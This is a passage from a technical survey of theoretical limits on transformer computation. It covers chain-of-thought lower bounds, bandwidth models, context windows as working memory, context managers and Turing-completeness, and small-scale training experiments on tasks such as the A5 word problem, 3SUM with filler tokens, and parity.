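The proof turns the model into a game with $L+2$ players, who each hold one block of the prompt, and $L$ rounds, one per layer. In each round, every player sends everything it knows to the players with earlier blocks. They reply with at most $2Hdp$ bits for each token in the sender's block, then forget what they were told, because positions in a text-generating model never receive information from later ones. The player with the question has only one token, so it gets very few bits in each round.

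After each round, the proof keeps a large set of possible early tables that would all have led to the same replies. Each round shrinks the set, but the tables are so long that many remain. After $L$ rounds, the last player has received the same messages for many versions of the longest table, and the question could still lead to many different entries in it. Two of the remaining versions differ at one of these entries, so, as with Faye's lists, the model gives the same answer for both and is wrong for one.

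The theorem also gives the first unconditional proof that chain of thought helps, meaning one that doesn't assume anything like TC0 ≠ P. A one-layer model of the same small size can solve the task if it writes down each intermediate result, but an $L$-layer model without chain of thought needs polynomial size.

However, the bound doesn't apply at realistic lengths. For two layers with the heads and precision above, it applies only to inputs of more than about $10^{1{,}355}$ tokens. It also doesn't rule out replacing a layer with more width, provided the width grows as a power of $n$. If a vector can hold the whole prompt, the limit disappears, through the same loophole as in saturated transformers.

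Later papers reuse the game. *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs* (2026) applies it to a related lookup task. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) applies it to models that mix ordinary attention with linear attention, which needs less computation because it keeps a running summary of the text. In these models, $L-1$ ordinary layers can't solve the task unless they are polynomially wide, even with $2^{3L^2}$ linear layers after each one. For $L = 3$, that is about 134 million linear layers after each ordinary layer.

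### Why the proof does not cover encoders

In an encoder, each position can read later positions as well as earlier ones. Chen and colleagues show that an encoder needs only about $2\log_2 L + 1$ layers for their task. The first layer copies the question to all positions, and the later layers double the reach of each table entry, as in the construction for graph connectivity. The same construction works in a text-generating model if the question comes before the tables, so much of the difficulty comes from the order of the prompt.

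Proving a similar lower bound for encoders would be a breakthrough in circuit complexity. Chen and colleagues consider circuits of symmetric gates, whose output depends only on how many of their inputs are 1. An encoder with $6L$ layers can simulate any such circuit of depth $L$ if $Hdp$ is of order $(s/n)^2$, where $s$ is the number of wires and each position may have its own weights. A proof that a task needs $Hdp$ of at least $n^\varepsilon$ in an 18-layer encoder would therefore show that every depth-3 symmetric circuit for the task needs about $n^{1+\varepsilon/2}$ wires. When the paper appeared, nobody could prove that any explicit problem needs more than order $n$ wires, even for depth-3 circuits. The bound for text-generating models avoids this barrier because it relies on early positions being unable to attend to the question.

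### A depth bound that depends on a conjecture

Chen and colleagues' bound covers at most about $\log \log n$ layers. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) obtained a stronger bound in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* by assuming a conjecture about computer clusters.

One hop in Sanford and colleagues' task means finding the last earlier occurrence of a letter and moving to the letter after it. In the string *b c a b d a*, one hop from the final *a* leads to *b*, and a second hop leads to *c*. A transformer can follow $k$ hops with $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers of constant width, because each layer can double the number of hops covered. Small models they trained on the task followed the same pattern, with four layers able to handle 4 hops, five layers 8 and six layers 16.

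To argue that fewer layers aren't enough, they show that a cluster of machines, each with much less memory than the input needs, can simulate an $L$-layer transformer in order $L$ rounds of messages. The conjecture is that such a cluster needs order $\log N$ rounds to tell one cycle of $N$ points from two cycles of $N/2$. If it holds, the hopping task needs order $\log k$ layers, provided that $k$ grows as a power of the input length (at most its square root) and the model's width times its number of heads stays well below $k$. A faster message protocol would disprove the conjecture and remove the support for this bound, but Chen and colleagues' bound doesn't depend on the conjecture.

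They also prove, without relying on a conjecture, that a one-layer model must write at least $k$ reasoning tokens to follow $k$ hops, unless the product of its width, number of heads and precision is at least order $N/k^6$, where $N$ is the input length. For this task, a chain of thought takes exponentially more sequential steps than extra layers do.

### Minimum chain lengths under hard attention

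For deeper models, the known lower bounds on chain length assume hard attention. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that parity, the median of $n$ numbers and the middle digit of a product of two $n$-digit binary numbers all need order $n$ reasoning tokens. Reachability in a directed graph with edges $E$ and points $V$ needs order $|E| \log |V|$. This is also linear in the input length, because the input gives each edge as two binary numbers.

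Although each head reads only one position, the whole input determines which one. A single head can therefore check whether all bits are 1 by looking for a 0 anywhere in the string, even though the answer depends on every bit. So parity's dependence on every bit does not by itself explain why it needs so many tokens.

The proof fixes some input bits and leaves the others free. Amiri and colleagues show that fixing a small share of the bits, say 10%, can restrict the attention heads so much that every vector depends on only a constant number of input positions. Each reasoning token then also depends on a constant number of bits, and fixing those bits too determines the whole chain and the answer. If the chain is much shorter than $n$, most of the input is still free but no longer affects the answer. A transformer with such a short chain therefore can't compute parity, which changes whenever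 any bit flips, or majority, which can't be determined by fixing a small share of the bits.

Regular languages in AC0 need no chain of thought, and all other regular languages need order $n$ tokens. The A5 word problem is outside AC0, so writing out the running products uses the fewest tokens possible under hard attention, up to a constant factor. The bounds hold even with a separate model for each $n$, of any width and vocabulary, as long as the numbers of layers and heads stay constant.

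Some of these bounds are nearly tight. For multiplication, Amiri and colleagues use the Fourier transform to construct a chain of order $n \log n$ tokens that computes the full product, while the school method takes order $n^2$ steps. Under hard attention, no polynomial number of filler tokens can replace a chain for computing parity.

### Limited information flow

Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Transmission*, suggest a different limit. They conjecture that language models can accurately pass only a small, constant amount of information between positions, however much their vectors could store. Their model of this, the bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO), cuts the input into a prefix and a suffix. Two things can cross the cut:

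- a summary of $a$ bits, which depends only on the prefix
- up to $b$ tokens of the prefix, which attention selects by scoring each one separately in light of the suffix

Both sides can do unlimited computation, but the method has to work wherever the cut falls. A problem is easy if constant $a$ and $b$ are enough for all input lengths. Parity is easy because a one-bit summary is enough. Regular languages are also easy because the summary only has to record the automaton's state, which takes six bits for the A5 word problem. Majority is hard because the summary needs about $\log_2 n$ bits for the count, which grows with the input length.

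In *Reasoning About Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) treat each reasoning token as one step of this kind and prove linear lower bounds on the number of steps needed for majority, reachability and triplet matching. In triplet matching, the task is to decide whether the last number in a list and two others sum to zero modulo some $m$.

In the proof for majority, suppose the summary has two bits and there are five inputs. Their prefixes share a long stretch of masking bits, half of them 1s, and differ only in five other bits. The number of 0s among those five bits is different for each prefix, from zero to four. Each input ends with a five-bit suffix that brings its total outside the masking bits to six 1s and four 0s, so the answer is yes for all five.

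A two-bit summary has only four possible values, so two of the prefixes have the same summary. Swapping the prefix with fewer 0s for the other changes the correct answer to no. But the masking bits sit where attention gives its highest scores, so the model attends to the same tokens as before. It therefore writes the same first reasoning token for both inputs, then the same second one, and so on until it gives the same answer. Each reasoning token requires only a constant number of extra masking bits, so the argument works for any chain whose length grows more slowly than $n$.

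For their upper bounds, Tomlinson and colleagues require that a machine with the same bandwidth limits can compute the summary too. Without this requirement, the model could copy out its input so that one side of any cut contains a complete copy, and unlimited computation could then solve every problem, even an undecidable one, with $n+1$ tokens. Under this rule, a running count in binary solves majority with order $n \log n$ tokens. For triplet matching, the model writes down the partner that each number would need and then checks whether it is in the list. For reachability, it searches the graph and updates the status of every point after each visit.

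Some hard problems can be solved with a chain of thought that grows more slowly than the input. In pointer chasing, each entry in a list of $n$ gives the position of another entry, and the task is to follow $\kappa$ of these pointers. No constant bandwidth is enough to do this in one step as $\kappa$ grows, but $\kappa$ reasoning tokens are enough, and $\kappa$ can be as small as $\log n$.

The table compares the BAPO and hard-attention results with the TC0 bound on a single forward pass.

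| Problem | In TC0? | Tokens under hard attention | Tokens under BAPO limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Yes | Order $n$ | 1 |
| A5 word problem | Not if TC0 ≠ NC1 | Order $n$ | 1 |
| Majority | Yes | Order $n$ | From order $n$ to $n \log n$ |
| Triplet matching | Yes | No published bound here | Order $n$ |
| Reachability, $m$ edges and $v$ points | Not if TC0 ≠ NL | Order $m \log v$ | From order $m$ to $v^2$ |

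The A5 word problem is harder than majority in circuit theory but easier in the BAPO model. The circuit bound accounts for how many steps must happen in sequence, which the BAPO model leaves out, but it doesn't account for how reliably a trained model passes on what it has computed.

### Tests on reasoning models

Tomlinson and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on the three problems at six input sizes from 5 to 101, with 500 instances per size. With reasoning off, GPT-5.2's accuracy soon fell to chance as the inputs grew. With reasoning on, it was nearly perfect at every effort setting, and its token use grew roughly linearly with input size. Gemini used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens for majority and triplet matching at size 101, but its accuracy on majority still fell to about 75%.

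The obvious methods are linear, so linear growth in token use doesn't prove that such growth is necessary. A comparison with easier tasks is more informative. When GPT-5.2 looked for the largest number in a list or checked whether two strings were equal, its token use levelled off and its accuracy stayed high.

The researchers also turned off GPT-5.2's internal reasoning and told it to reason in a fixed number of words. Limits of 50 and 100 words recovered only part of the lost accuracy on triplet matching and reachability, but 200 words were enough for nearly perfect accuracy even at size 101. The model's usual chains were therefore much longer than necessary. The results on majority were unclear because GPT-5.2 often refused to count step by step or jumped to a wrong total.

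Bandwidth alone probably doesn't explain the failures on majority. In Schnabel and colleagues' construction, a seven-bit summary is enough to decide the majority of 101 bits in one step, and even GPT-3's vectors hold far more than seven bits. Either models can't reliably pass on even seven of those bits, or they haven't learned to count in a single pass.

### What carries over to softmax models

The composition bounds of Peng and colleagues and of Chen and colleagues apply directly to softmax attention, but the hard-attention bounds don't, because softmax can average over many positions. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) constructs a four-layer softmax transformer that computes parity at every length without reasoning tokens. The construction needs no layer normalisation and no position vectors that depend on $n$, and it works in text-generating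 models.

For the A5 word problem, Li and colleagues' result implies only that a log-precision softmax model needs more than order $\log n$ tokens, if TC0 ≠ NC1. This is far below the linear bound for hard attention. For any given polynomial length, some problems need chains at least that long, because a computer can simulate a transformer quickly and some problems provably take a long time to solve. But as Tomlinson and colleagues note, nobody has useful lower bounds on the time needed to solve specific problems such as reachability.

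### Why parity still seems to need a chain

Parity is in TC0, and a four-layer transformer can compute it, but transformers consistently have difficulty learning it on long inputs unless they write out intermediate results. The likely reason is that parity's sensitivity, the number of input bits that would each change the answer if flipped on its own, is always the full input length $n$.

Kozachinskiy and colleagues show that the average sensitivity of a one-layer softmax transformer of fixed size grows only about as fast as $\sqrt{n}$, up to logarithmic factors. Parity has average sensitivity $n$, so it needs at least two layers. Hsu (2026), in *Lower bounds for one-layer transformers that compute parity*, shows that if a rational function turns the layer's output into an answer, the number of heads times the function's degree must grow in proportion to $n$, however wide the value vectors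 are. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) shows that a single layer with $k$ heads can compute the parity of $k$ bits but not of $k+1$.

With more layers, a transformer can compute parity without a chain of thought, but training rarely finds the weights for long inputs. Hahn and Rofin (2024), as described by Amiri and colleagues, showed that transformers can represent functions this sensitive to their input only at very sharp minima, where small changes to the weights ruin the result. Writing out the running parities avoids the problem because each new token depends on only two bits, the previous parity and the next input bit.

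*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from learning theory. Its bound on a trained model's error grows exponentially with input length when the model answers parity in one pass, but only linearly when it uses chain of thought. These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that one-pass learning must fail.

In Amiri and colleagues' experiments on strings of up to 500 bits, small transformers learned parity when the chain contained only every second or third running parity, but not when it was much sparser. Filler tokens helped far less, even when there were many more of them than input bits. It is an open question whether a softmax model could learn a chain that grows more slowly than $n$, for parity or any of their other problems.

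## Formal models of a fixed context window

A transformer that simulates a Turing machine by writing one token per step must be able to read everything it has written, so its context window must grow with the running time. But a real model's window has a fixed size. When a computation is too long for the window, the problems the system can solve depend on how much of the old text it keeps and where.

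A longer context can mean a longer input, which makes the task larger, or a longer window, which gives the model more working memory. A larger task doesn't always need more memory. If a model reads the A5 word problem one permutation at a time, a longer sequence takes more steps, but six bits are always enough to store the current arrangement of the five elements. A short input can also require a long computation. Every Sudoku has 81 cells, but some take a search of millions of steps.

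### The window as working memory

Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, proved that a window of a given length is worth exactly as much as a Turing machine's memory of that length. Let WINDOW[$s(n)$] be the set of problems that transformers of constant size and precision can solve if each new token depends only on the last $s(n)$ tokens. Let SPACE[$s(n)$] be the set that Turing machines can solve with $s(n)$ tape cells. Both definitions ignore constant factors, and neither limits the number of steps. Then

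$$\mathsf{WINDOW}[s(n)] = \mathsf{SPACE}[s(n)] \quad \text{whenever } s(n) \ge n .$$

One direction is easy to prove, because a Turing machine can simulate the transformer by storing the last $s(n)$ tokens, computing the next token in about the same amount of extra space, adding it to the store and deleting the oldest one.

For the other direction, Li and Wang used a Post machine, an automaton whose only memory is a queue. It reads and deletes symbols at the front and adds new ones at the back. A full context window already behaves like this, because each new token pushes out the oldest. In the construction, every token stands for a tape symbol together with a machine state, and the model produces the next token as follows:

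1. Attention fetches the symbol from the oldest token in the window, which is about to drop out.
2. The newest token supplies the machine's current state.
3. The feedforward step looks up the transition rule and returns a new symbol and a new state, which together form the next token.

This takes one layer with one attention head. Constant precision is enough because the head always attends to the position the same distance back and never has to average over many positions. To handle longer inputs, Li and Wang change only the position encoding, which marks where the window begins.

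This simulation lengthens the chain of thought. The queue stores the Turing machine's tape as a loop that turns in one direction, so moving the tape pointer one cell to the right takes one token, but moving it one cell to the left takes almost a full turn. With a window of 1,000 tokens, a single step to the left takes about 1,000 tokens. A computation of $t$ steps can therefore take on the order of $t \cdot s(n)$ tokens.

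Most of this slowdown is avoidable. In *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (Li and Wang, 2025), each tape becomes two stacks, and each stack is spread over several queues of increasing size. Most operations affect only the smallest queue, and the model rarely has to move symbols between the large ones. For a machine with $k$ tapes, the number of tokens per step is of order

$$s(n)^{6k/K},$$

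where $K$ is the number of attention heads per layer times the number of layers. For the largest GPT-3 model, $K$ is $96 \times 96 = 9{,}216$. With two tapes and a window of a million tokens, the expression comes to about 1.02, which leaves only a constant factor.

Simulating a Turing machine also wastes tokens on moving its pointer. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (2026) instead simulates programs that can jump to any address. A program of $t$ instructions takes on the order of $t \log^2(n+t)$ tokens, or $t \log(n+t)$ if it never multiplies.

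### Memory and time

With a window polynomial in $n$, a transformer can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable in polynomial memory. PSPACE contains P, and most theorists believe it is much larger. With only polynomially many reasoning tokens, a transformer can solve only the problems in P, so the gain comes from generating far more text than fits in the window at once. For example, trying every setting of 50 yes-or-no variables requires storing little more than the current setting, but there are about $10^{15}$ settings to try. A polynomial window makes such problems solvable in principle, but they can still take too many tokens to solve in practice.

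A computation can need far fewer memory cells than steps. Li and Wang cite a 2025 theorem by Ryan Williams that any computation of $t$ steps fits in memory of order $\sqrt{t \log t}$. For a trillion steps, that is about 6 million cells, up to a constant factor. The method saves memory by recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them, which takes many more steps.

Complexity theorists proved in the 1960s that Turing machines can solve more problems when their memory grows faster, for instance as $n^2$ instead of $n$. By the equivalence, the same holds for context windows, without any unproven assumption like TC0 ≠ NC1. Doubling the window does not change the class of solvable problems, because a model could get the same effect from a larger vocabulary in which each token stands for a pair of old ones.

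The number of tokens in the window can understate a model's memory. Zhou and Lu's looped model needs a shorter window, but it stores separate attention vectors for each repetition of its layers, so its total memory stays about the same.

### Erasing finished reasoning

A sliding window always discards the oldest token, even if later steps depend on it. *PENCIL* (Yang, Srebro and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the model mark what to discard. The model writes one marker when it starts a subproblem, a second before the answer and a third after it. A simple program then deletes the reasoning between the first two markers, along with all three markers, and keeps the answer. Subproblems can be nested, like function calls.

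This suits searches that try one option, fail and go back. Without erasing, the text contains every branch the model has tried. With erasing, it contains only the current branch and the results of finished ones. Yang and colleagues measured the longest text for three kinds of problem:

| Problem | Longest text without erasing | With erasing |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfying a logical formula with 10 variables | 13,804 tokens | 2,507 tokens |
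| Evaluating a formula with 10 "for all" or "there exists" variables | 151,661 tokens | 649 tokens |
| Einstein's puzzle: deducing who owns the fish from clues about five houses | 151,192 tokens | 3,335 tokens |

The researchers then trained small transformers with a window of 2,048 tokens. On Einstein's puzzle, a model with 25 million parameters reached 97% accuracy with erasing and 25% with an ordinary chain of thought, which is close to guessing. The comparison favors erasing, because the ordinary chains were up to 70 times too long for the window and the researchers cut them off. It shows that erasing removes the memory limit, but it is weak evidence that erasing improves reasoning when memory is plentiful. A separate test with no limit on the window gives some support for that, since models with erasing reached their best accuracy on formulas with three to six variables using less training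 computation.

Yang and colleagues also proved that a transformer with erasing can simulate a Turing machine that runs for $T$ steps in memory $S$, using order $T$ tokens and a window of order $S$. The main difficulty is deciding when to erase. Suppose the machine's memory takes 1,000 tokens to write out. If the model wrote a fresh copy after every step and deleted everything else, each step would take about 1,000 tokens. Instead, their model makes a copy only when the text is more than twice as long as the copy would be. By then it has simulated about 1,000 steps, so copying adds only about one token per step, and the text never grows much beyond twice the necessary length. Unlike Li and Wang's construction, theirs needs precision that grows with the logarithm of the memory.

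Brösamle and Eckstein proved a similar result for softmax attention with low precision. Their model periodically writes a summary of the machine's state and continues from the summary alone. Its depth and width then grow with the logarithm of the memory the task needs, rather than the logarithm of its running time.

They tested the idea on Sudoku by training small transformers to imitate a standard search algorithm. With summaries, six layers were enough. Without them, a model of the same size did badly when the search ran to many thousands of tokens, even though it had trained on texts of up to 16,384 tokens. Adding two layers fixed this, but using 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers made almost no difference. This matches their theory, in which longer texts need larger models, whereas earlier constructions had suggested higher precision.

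A 12-layer model with summaries, trained only on puzzles that took at most 4,096 tokens, solved 92 of the 100 hardest test puzzles, each of which took between 1 and 9 million tokens. The model could go so far beyond its training because harder Sudokus take longer to search but need no more memory, so each stretch of text between summaries looked much like those it had seen in training. It was also reliable, with eight failures over more than 92 million tokens, or less than one fatal mistake per ten million. But the summaries followed a fixed format that recorded the exact state of the search, and most tasks given to language models have no such format.

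### One system or a family of models

All of these theorems let some resource, usually the window, grow with the problem. *Position* (Cui, Wei and He, 2026) argues that the theorems therefore don't show that transformers are Turing-complete. Turing-completeness requires that, for any computable function, a single system computes it on inputs of every length. A construction that uses a longer window or higher precision for longer inputs describes a family of models, much as circuit complexity uses a different circuit for each $n$.

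Cui and colleagues surveyed earlier proofs and found that every proof in this group lets the window grow, and that only two keep precision constant. They include Li and Wang's proof in the group even though only the position encoding changes. They also include proofs about looped transformers, because these transformers also need a longer window for a longer input.

One formal model of a deployed system has three fixed parts: a transformer, a rule for choosing the next token from its output, and a context manager. The context manager decides which tokens the transformer sees once the text exceeds the window. It may also store text outside the window.

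The distinction is useful, but it sets a strict standard under which no physical computer is Turing-complete if its storage is also fixed. People normally call a laptop a general-purpose computer because its program would still work if someone kept adding storage. Li and Wang's transformer is general-purpose in nearly the same sense, since a simple formula adapts it to any window size. If a system's window can't be extended, the context manager determines whether any of its storage can grow.

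### Summarising old text

Many chat and coding tools replace old text with a summary when the window fills up. In the version Cui and colleagues analyse, the manager gives the model as much of the input as fits, asks for a summary and puts the summary in front of the remaining input. The manager repeats this until the model has read everything.

Such a system is a finite automaton. It retains only the text in its window, which has a finite number of possible contents. The next contents depend only on the current ones and the next part of the input, so each possible window can serve as a state. Cui and colleagues prove this by simulating the system with a Turing machine that uses constant memory and reads its input once from left to right. The system can therefore recognise only regular languages.

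This rules out checking whether the second half of a text repeats the first. Once the halves are long enough, some two different first halves must leave the same contents in the window, so the system can't distinguish them. The same argument applies to recognizing palindromes and to checking whether one binary number is the sum of two others.

These limits differ from those of a single forward pass. A single pass probably can't solve the A5 word problem, but a summarising system can solve it easily. Recognising palindromes is hard for a summarising system but easy for a single pass whose context holds the whole input, because a constant-depth circuit can compare all the matching pairs of letters at once.

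### Putting old text in a queue

A different manager keeps the whole text in a queue and gives the model only the front of it. At each step, the manager adds the one token the model writes to the back of the queue and deletes the token at the front. Text outside the window stays in the queue and moves into the window later.

Cui and colleagues show that these systems can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve in memory proportional to $n$. The upper limit holds because the queue never gets longer than the input, so a Turing machine can store it and simulate the model. To show that the systems can solve all of these problems, they use a construction from *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) that needs a window of only two tokens.

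The queue again holds the Turing machine's tape, and a mark on one token shows the position of the pointer. At each step the model sees the first two tokens and copies the first one to the back. If the second token has the mark, the model adds a mark to its copy. If the first has it, the copy loses it. With four tokens and the mark on C, the queue changes like this:

| Step | Queue | What the model does |
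|---|---|---|
| Start | A B C* D | Copies A unchanged |
| 1 | B C* D A | Copies B and adds the mark |
| 2 | C* D A B* | Copies C and removes the mark |
| 3 | D A B* C | The mark is now on B |

Moving the mark to the right is much harder, because the model sees only the token it is copying and that token's right-hand neighbour. Information can therefore travel only to the left, so a signal has to go all the way round the loop to reach the next token on the right. Schuurmans and colleagues use several signals that move at different speeds to detect when one has arrived. For a queue of $n$ tokens, a single move to the right takes $n(n-1)^2 + n + 1$ steps, which is about a billion calls to the model when $n$ is 1,000.

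The system becomes a full Turing machine if the model can write two tokens instead of one when the pointer reaches the end of the tape, which lengthens the queue by one cell. Schuurmans and colleagues translated a small universal Turing machine, with 15 states and two symbols, into 2,027 rules. They then wrote a single prompt that made Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro apply every rule correctly when it always output its most likely token. Checking each rule individually was enough to cover computations of any length, because the rules include every combination of tokens the model receives.

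### Readable and writable memory

Agents usually have more convenient storage, such as files they can open and change. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, connected Google's 540-billion-parameter model Flan-U-PaLM to a dictionary of unlimited size. A short program fetched the next prompt from the dictionary, filled in any stored values the prompt referenced, and sent it to the model. It then searched the model's output for instructions such as "store 1 at this address" and carried them out.

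With this setup, the model simulated the same 15-state machine. Schuurmans checked all 29 combinations of state and symbol that required a different prompt, and the model got each one right. The system is therefore universal, but the model contributes little more than a 29-row table, and a few lines of ordinary code could replace it. The dictionary handles the rest of the computation.

Across these systems, the computational class depends on how much storage can grow and whether the model can change it.

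| What happens to text outside the window | Storage | What the system can solve |
|---|---|---|
| The model replaces it with a summary | Constant | At most the regular languages |
| It waits in a queue, and the model writes one token per step | Proportional to the input | Everything solvable in memory proportional to $n$ |
| It waits in a queue, and the model may write two tokens per step | Unlimited | Everything a Turing machine can solve |
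| The model reads and writes external memory | Unlimited | Everything a Turing machine can solve |

The transformer can be equally small in every row, and making it larger doesn't move the system to a different row. Cui and colleagues point out that a context manager that can run Python programs makes the system Turing-complete regardless of the model. They therefore restrict their results to managers that perform only simple operations, such as moving tokens in a queue.

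### How much a finite number of states rules out

With 100,000 token types, a window of a million tokens has about $10^{5{,}000{,}000}$ possible contents, so it can hold about 16.6 million bits, or 2 megabytes. A summarising system with such a window is a finite automaton, but this rules out very little in practice. A laptop without external storage is also a finite automaton, and it can still check palindromes in practice.

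If summaries can take up half the window and lose nothing, the system can check palindromes of up to about a million tokens. The quality of the summary is likely to matter at much shorter lengths. A 2,000-token summary can encode about 33,000 bits, but prose written for human readers holds fewer. A system that summarises a long project in a few pages can lose a detail it needs later, however many states it has in theory.

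The result also assumes that the system reads its input only once. An agent that can reopen a file needs to remember much less. To check whether a trillion-token file is a palindrome in one reading, it would have to store half a trillion tokens. If it can reread the file, it only has to remember which pair of tokens to compare next, which takes two 12-digit numbers. Rereading doesn't change the class of languages the system can recognise, because a finite automaton that can move back and forth over its input still recognises only regular languages, and a fixed window can't hold position numbers of unlimited length. In practice, though, a million-token window can hold the position numbers for any real file.

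Agents that can also write files or run code are limited by storage, running time and how reliably the model chooses what to save, what to look up and which program to run, rather than by the window's capacity. Turing-completeness does not guarantee that reliability. Schuurmans could not get Flan-U-PaLM to evaluate if-then-else statements reliably, and had to rewrite every instruction without an "else" before the universal computer worked.

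## Experiments with transformers trained from scratch

The constructions in the earlier sections set a model's weights by hand. Developers instead find weights by gradient descent, which starts from random values and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the error on training examples. Training may never find weights that provably exist. Researchers test this by training small transformers on artificial tasks such as the A5 word problem and comparing the results with the theorems.

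### Depth and width on the A5 word problem

The most direct test is in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, where Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers to solve the A5 word problem in one forward pass. They trained one series of models with 6 to 24 layers at a fixed width of 512, and another with widths from 128 to 1,024 at a fixed depth of 6 layers. They trained each model on 100 million sequences.

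At every position, the model had to output the product of all the permutations so far. The training labels included every running product, but the model never read its own outputs, so this was not chain of thought. Even with these labels, the models could not learn directly from long sequences. Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that the later positions only add noise to training while a model still gets the early ones wrong. They therefore started with sequences of two permutations and doubled the length in stages, up to 128 in some runs and 512 in others.

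For each model they recorded $n$, the furthest position at which it was still right at least 95% of the time, and they kept the best run for each combination of depth and width. With $d$ for the number of layers and $w$ for the width, two straight lines fit the results closely:

$$d = 4.8\log_2 n - 15.8 \;\;\text{(width 512)} \qquad\qquad n = 7.2\log_2 w - 41.7 \;\;\text{(6 layers)}$$

| Layers, at width 512 | Permutations handled, by the fit | Width, at 6 layers | Permutations handled, by the fit |
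|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 23 | 128 | 9 |
| 12 | 55 | 256 | 16 |
| 18 | 132 | 512 | 23 |
| 24 | 313 | 1,024 | 30 |

Adding about five layers doubles the number of permutations a model can handle, while doubling the width adds only about seven. Parameter count does not explain the difference. By the usual formula of $12w^2$ parameters per layer, a model with 24 layers of width 512 and one with 6 layers of width 1,024 both have about 75 million parameters, but according to the fits, the deeper model handles ten times as many permutations.

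According to the second formula, a 6-layer model would need a width of about $2^{49}$, or more than $10^{30}$ parameters per layer, to reach 313 permutations. This figure is extrapolated from four widths, the largest being $2^{10}$, so it illustrates how steep the fitted line is and shouldn't be taken as a prediction.

The depth results agree well with the theory, though the trained models needed far fewer layers than the theoretical construction on short sequences. With 24 layers, Merrill and Sabharwal's hand-built construction for regular languages handles only 16 permutations. The trained models needed slightly more layers than the construction for each doubling in length, so if the fit held at any length, the two would need the same number of layers at around 67 million permutations.

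The width results are weaker evidence. Merrill and Sabharwal read them as confirming that width must grow exponentially with $n$, but lengths from 9 to 30 are too narrow a range to establish how it grows. The limit at 6 layers also seems to come partly from training. Saunshi and colleagues' construction needs only one layer per doubling of the sequence length, so 6 layers should be enough for 64 permutations. Its widest step has 3,636 values, which would fit into a model of width 1,024 with a feedforward step of the usual size, but the trained model of that width handled only about 30 permutations.

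### Learning to use filler tokens

In theory, filler tokens let a model do more computation in parallel. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) tested whether a model can learn to use them this way. The main task is a version of 3SUM in which each item is a short string of digits, and the model must decide whether three of the items add up to zero in every digit, ignoring carries. For the items 05, 75, 22 and 13, the answer is yes, because the first digits of the last three (7+2+1) and their second digits (5+2+3) both add up to 10, which counts as 0 when the carry is ignored.

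An attention layer compares pairs of positions, but this task requires checking triples. Filler tokens, here dots, can let the model do this over two layers. In the first, each dot adds up a pair of items. In the next, it looks for a third item that cancels the sum. The answer position then checks whether any dot found one.

The researchers trained a 4-layer model with 34 million parameters and gave it about $n^2$ dots for $n$ items. With six items of three digits each, it learned the task with or without dots. With twelve items, it was always right with dots but only 66% accurate without them, which is close to guessing. The models without dots had trained for five times as many steps.

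To test whether the dots held useful results, Pfau and colleagues froze a trained model and retrained only its last attention layer to answer from fewer dots. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of them. This fits the intended method, since $n^2/2$ dots are enough to hold every pair once. Other models had learned an easier version of the task without dots. In a model trained on that version with dots, 2% of them were enough.

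The experiment does not prove that a four-layer transformer needs the dots to solve 3SUM. Pfau and colleagues acknowledge that the known limits would allow a model with only 10 million parameters to solve it for up to 10,000 items. They consider that bound unrealistically generous, because a model is likely to fail to learn the task well before inputs get that long.

The model also needed unusual training data, in which half of the examples had the pair sums written out in place of the dots. Models trained on dots alone reached about 71%, no better than with no filler. Pfau and colleagues also tried written chains that went through the triples one by one and checked a second digit only if the first had summed to zero. In eight of nine runs, training on these chains did not help the model use dots. Most reasoning in ordinary text is also step by step, so it probably teaches models little about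 using filler.

Filler also helped with a task that needed far fewer dots. The model had to count pairs of items that sum to zero, but the items were scrambled, and only the last input token specified how. The model therefore couldn't start solving the problem at earlier positions, much as in Chen and colleagues' lookup task, where the question comes after the tables. Accuracy was 79% without filler, 94% with it and 95% with the unscrambled items written out.

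London and Kanade ran a similar experiment on parity with two-layer models and strings of 20 to 300 bits. No model did better than chance when it trained only on the final answer, so they added hints. With $n$ filler tokens, the label for the $j$-th filler token was $t_j$, which is 1 if the string contains at least $j$ ones. Computing these values is the first half of the standard circuit for parity, which then gets the answer from $t_1 - t_2 + t_3 - \dots$ A model without filler can compute these values only at its last position, so they gave it the running parities as hints instead.

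Without filler, accuracy fell to chance by 100 bits. When London and Kanade let every position read the whole string, the model was nearly perfect up to about 200 bits, and the model with filler did even better. However, the hints were not equally useful, because the values $t_j$ split the problem into two easy steps, while each running parity is itself a parity problem that the model has to solve in two layers. The comparison therefore mixes the benefit of filler with the benefit of better hints.

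### Training on written steps

In 2023, Feng and colleagues reported that transformers failed to learn arithmetic, systems of equations and dynamic programming problems from answers alone, but learned them reliably from step-by-step solutions. In 2024, Li and colleagues tested transformers on four tasks chosen for their complexity class. One was addition modulo a fixed number, which is in TC0. The other three were serial tasks, namely composing permutations of five objects, evaluating a circuit, and iterated squaring, which means computing $r^{2^n}$ modulo $p$. The obvious method for iterated squaring is to square $r$ and then each result in turn, $n$ times in all, and many researchers conjecture that no parallel method is faster. Chain of thought greatly improved accuracy on the serial tasks, especially in models with few layers.

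The A5 fit suggests that a transformer would need about 32 layers to compose 1,000 permutations without writing out intermediate steps, somewhat more than Merrill and Sabharwal tested. A few layers are enough when the model writes out the steps.

### Why parity is hard to learn

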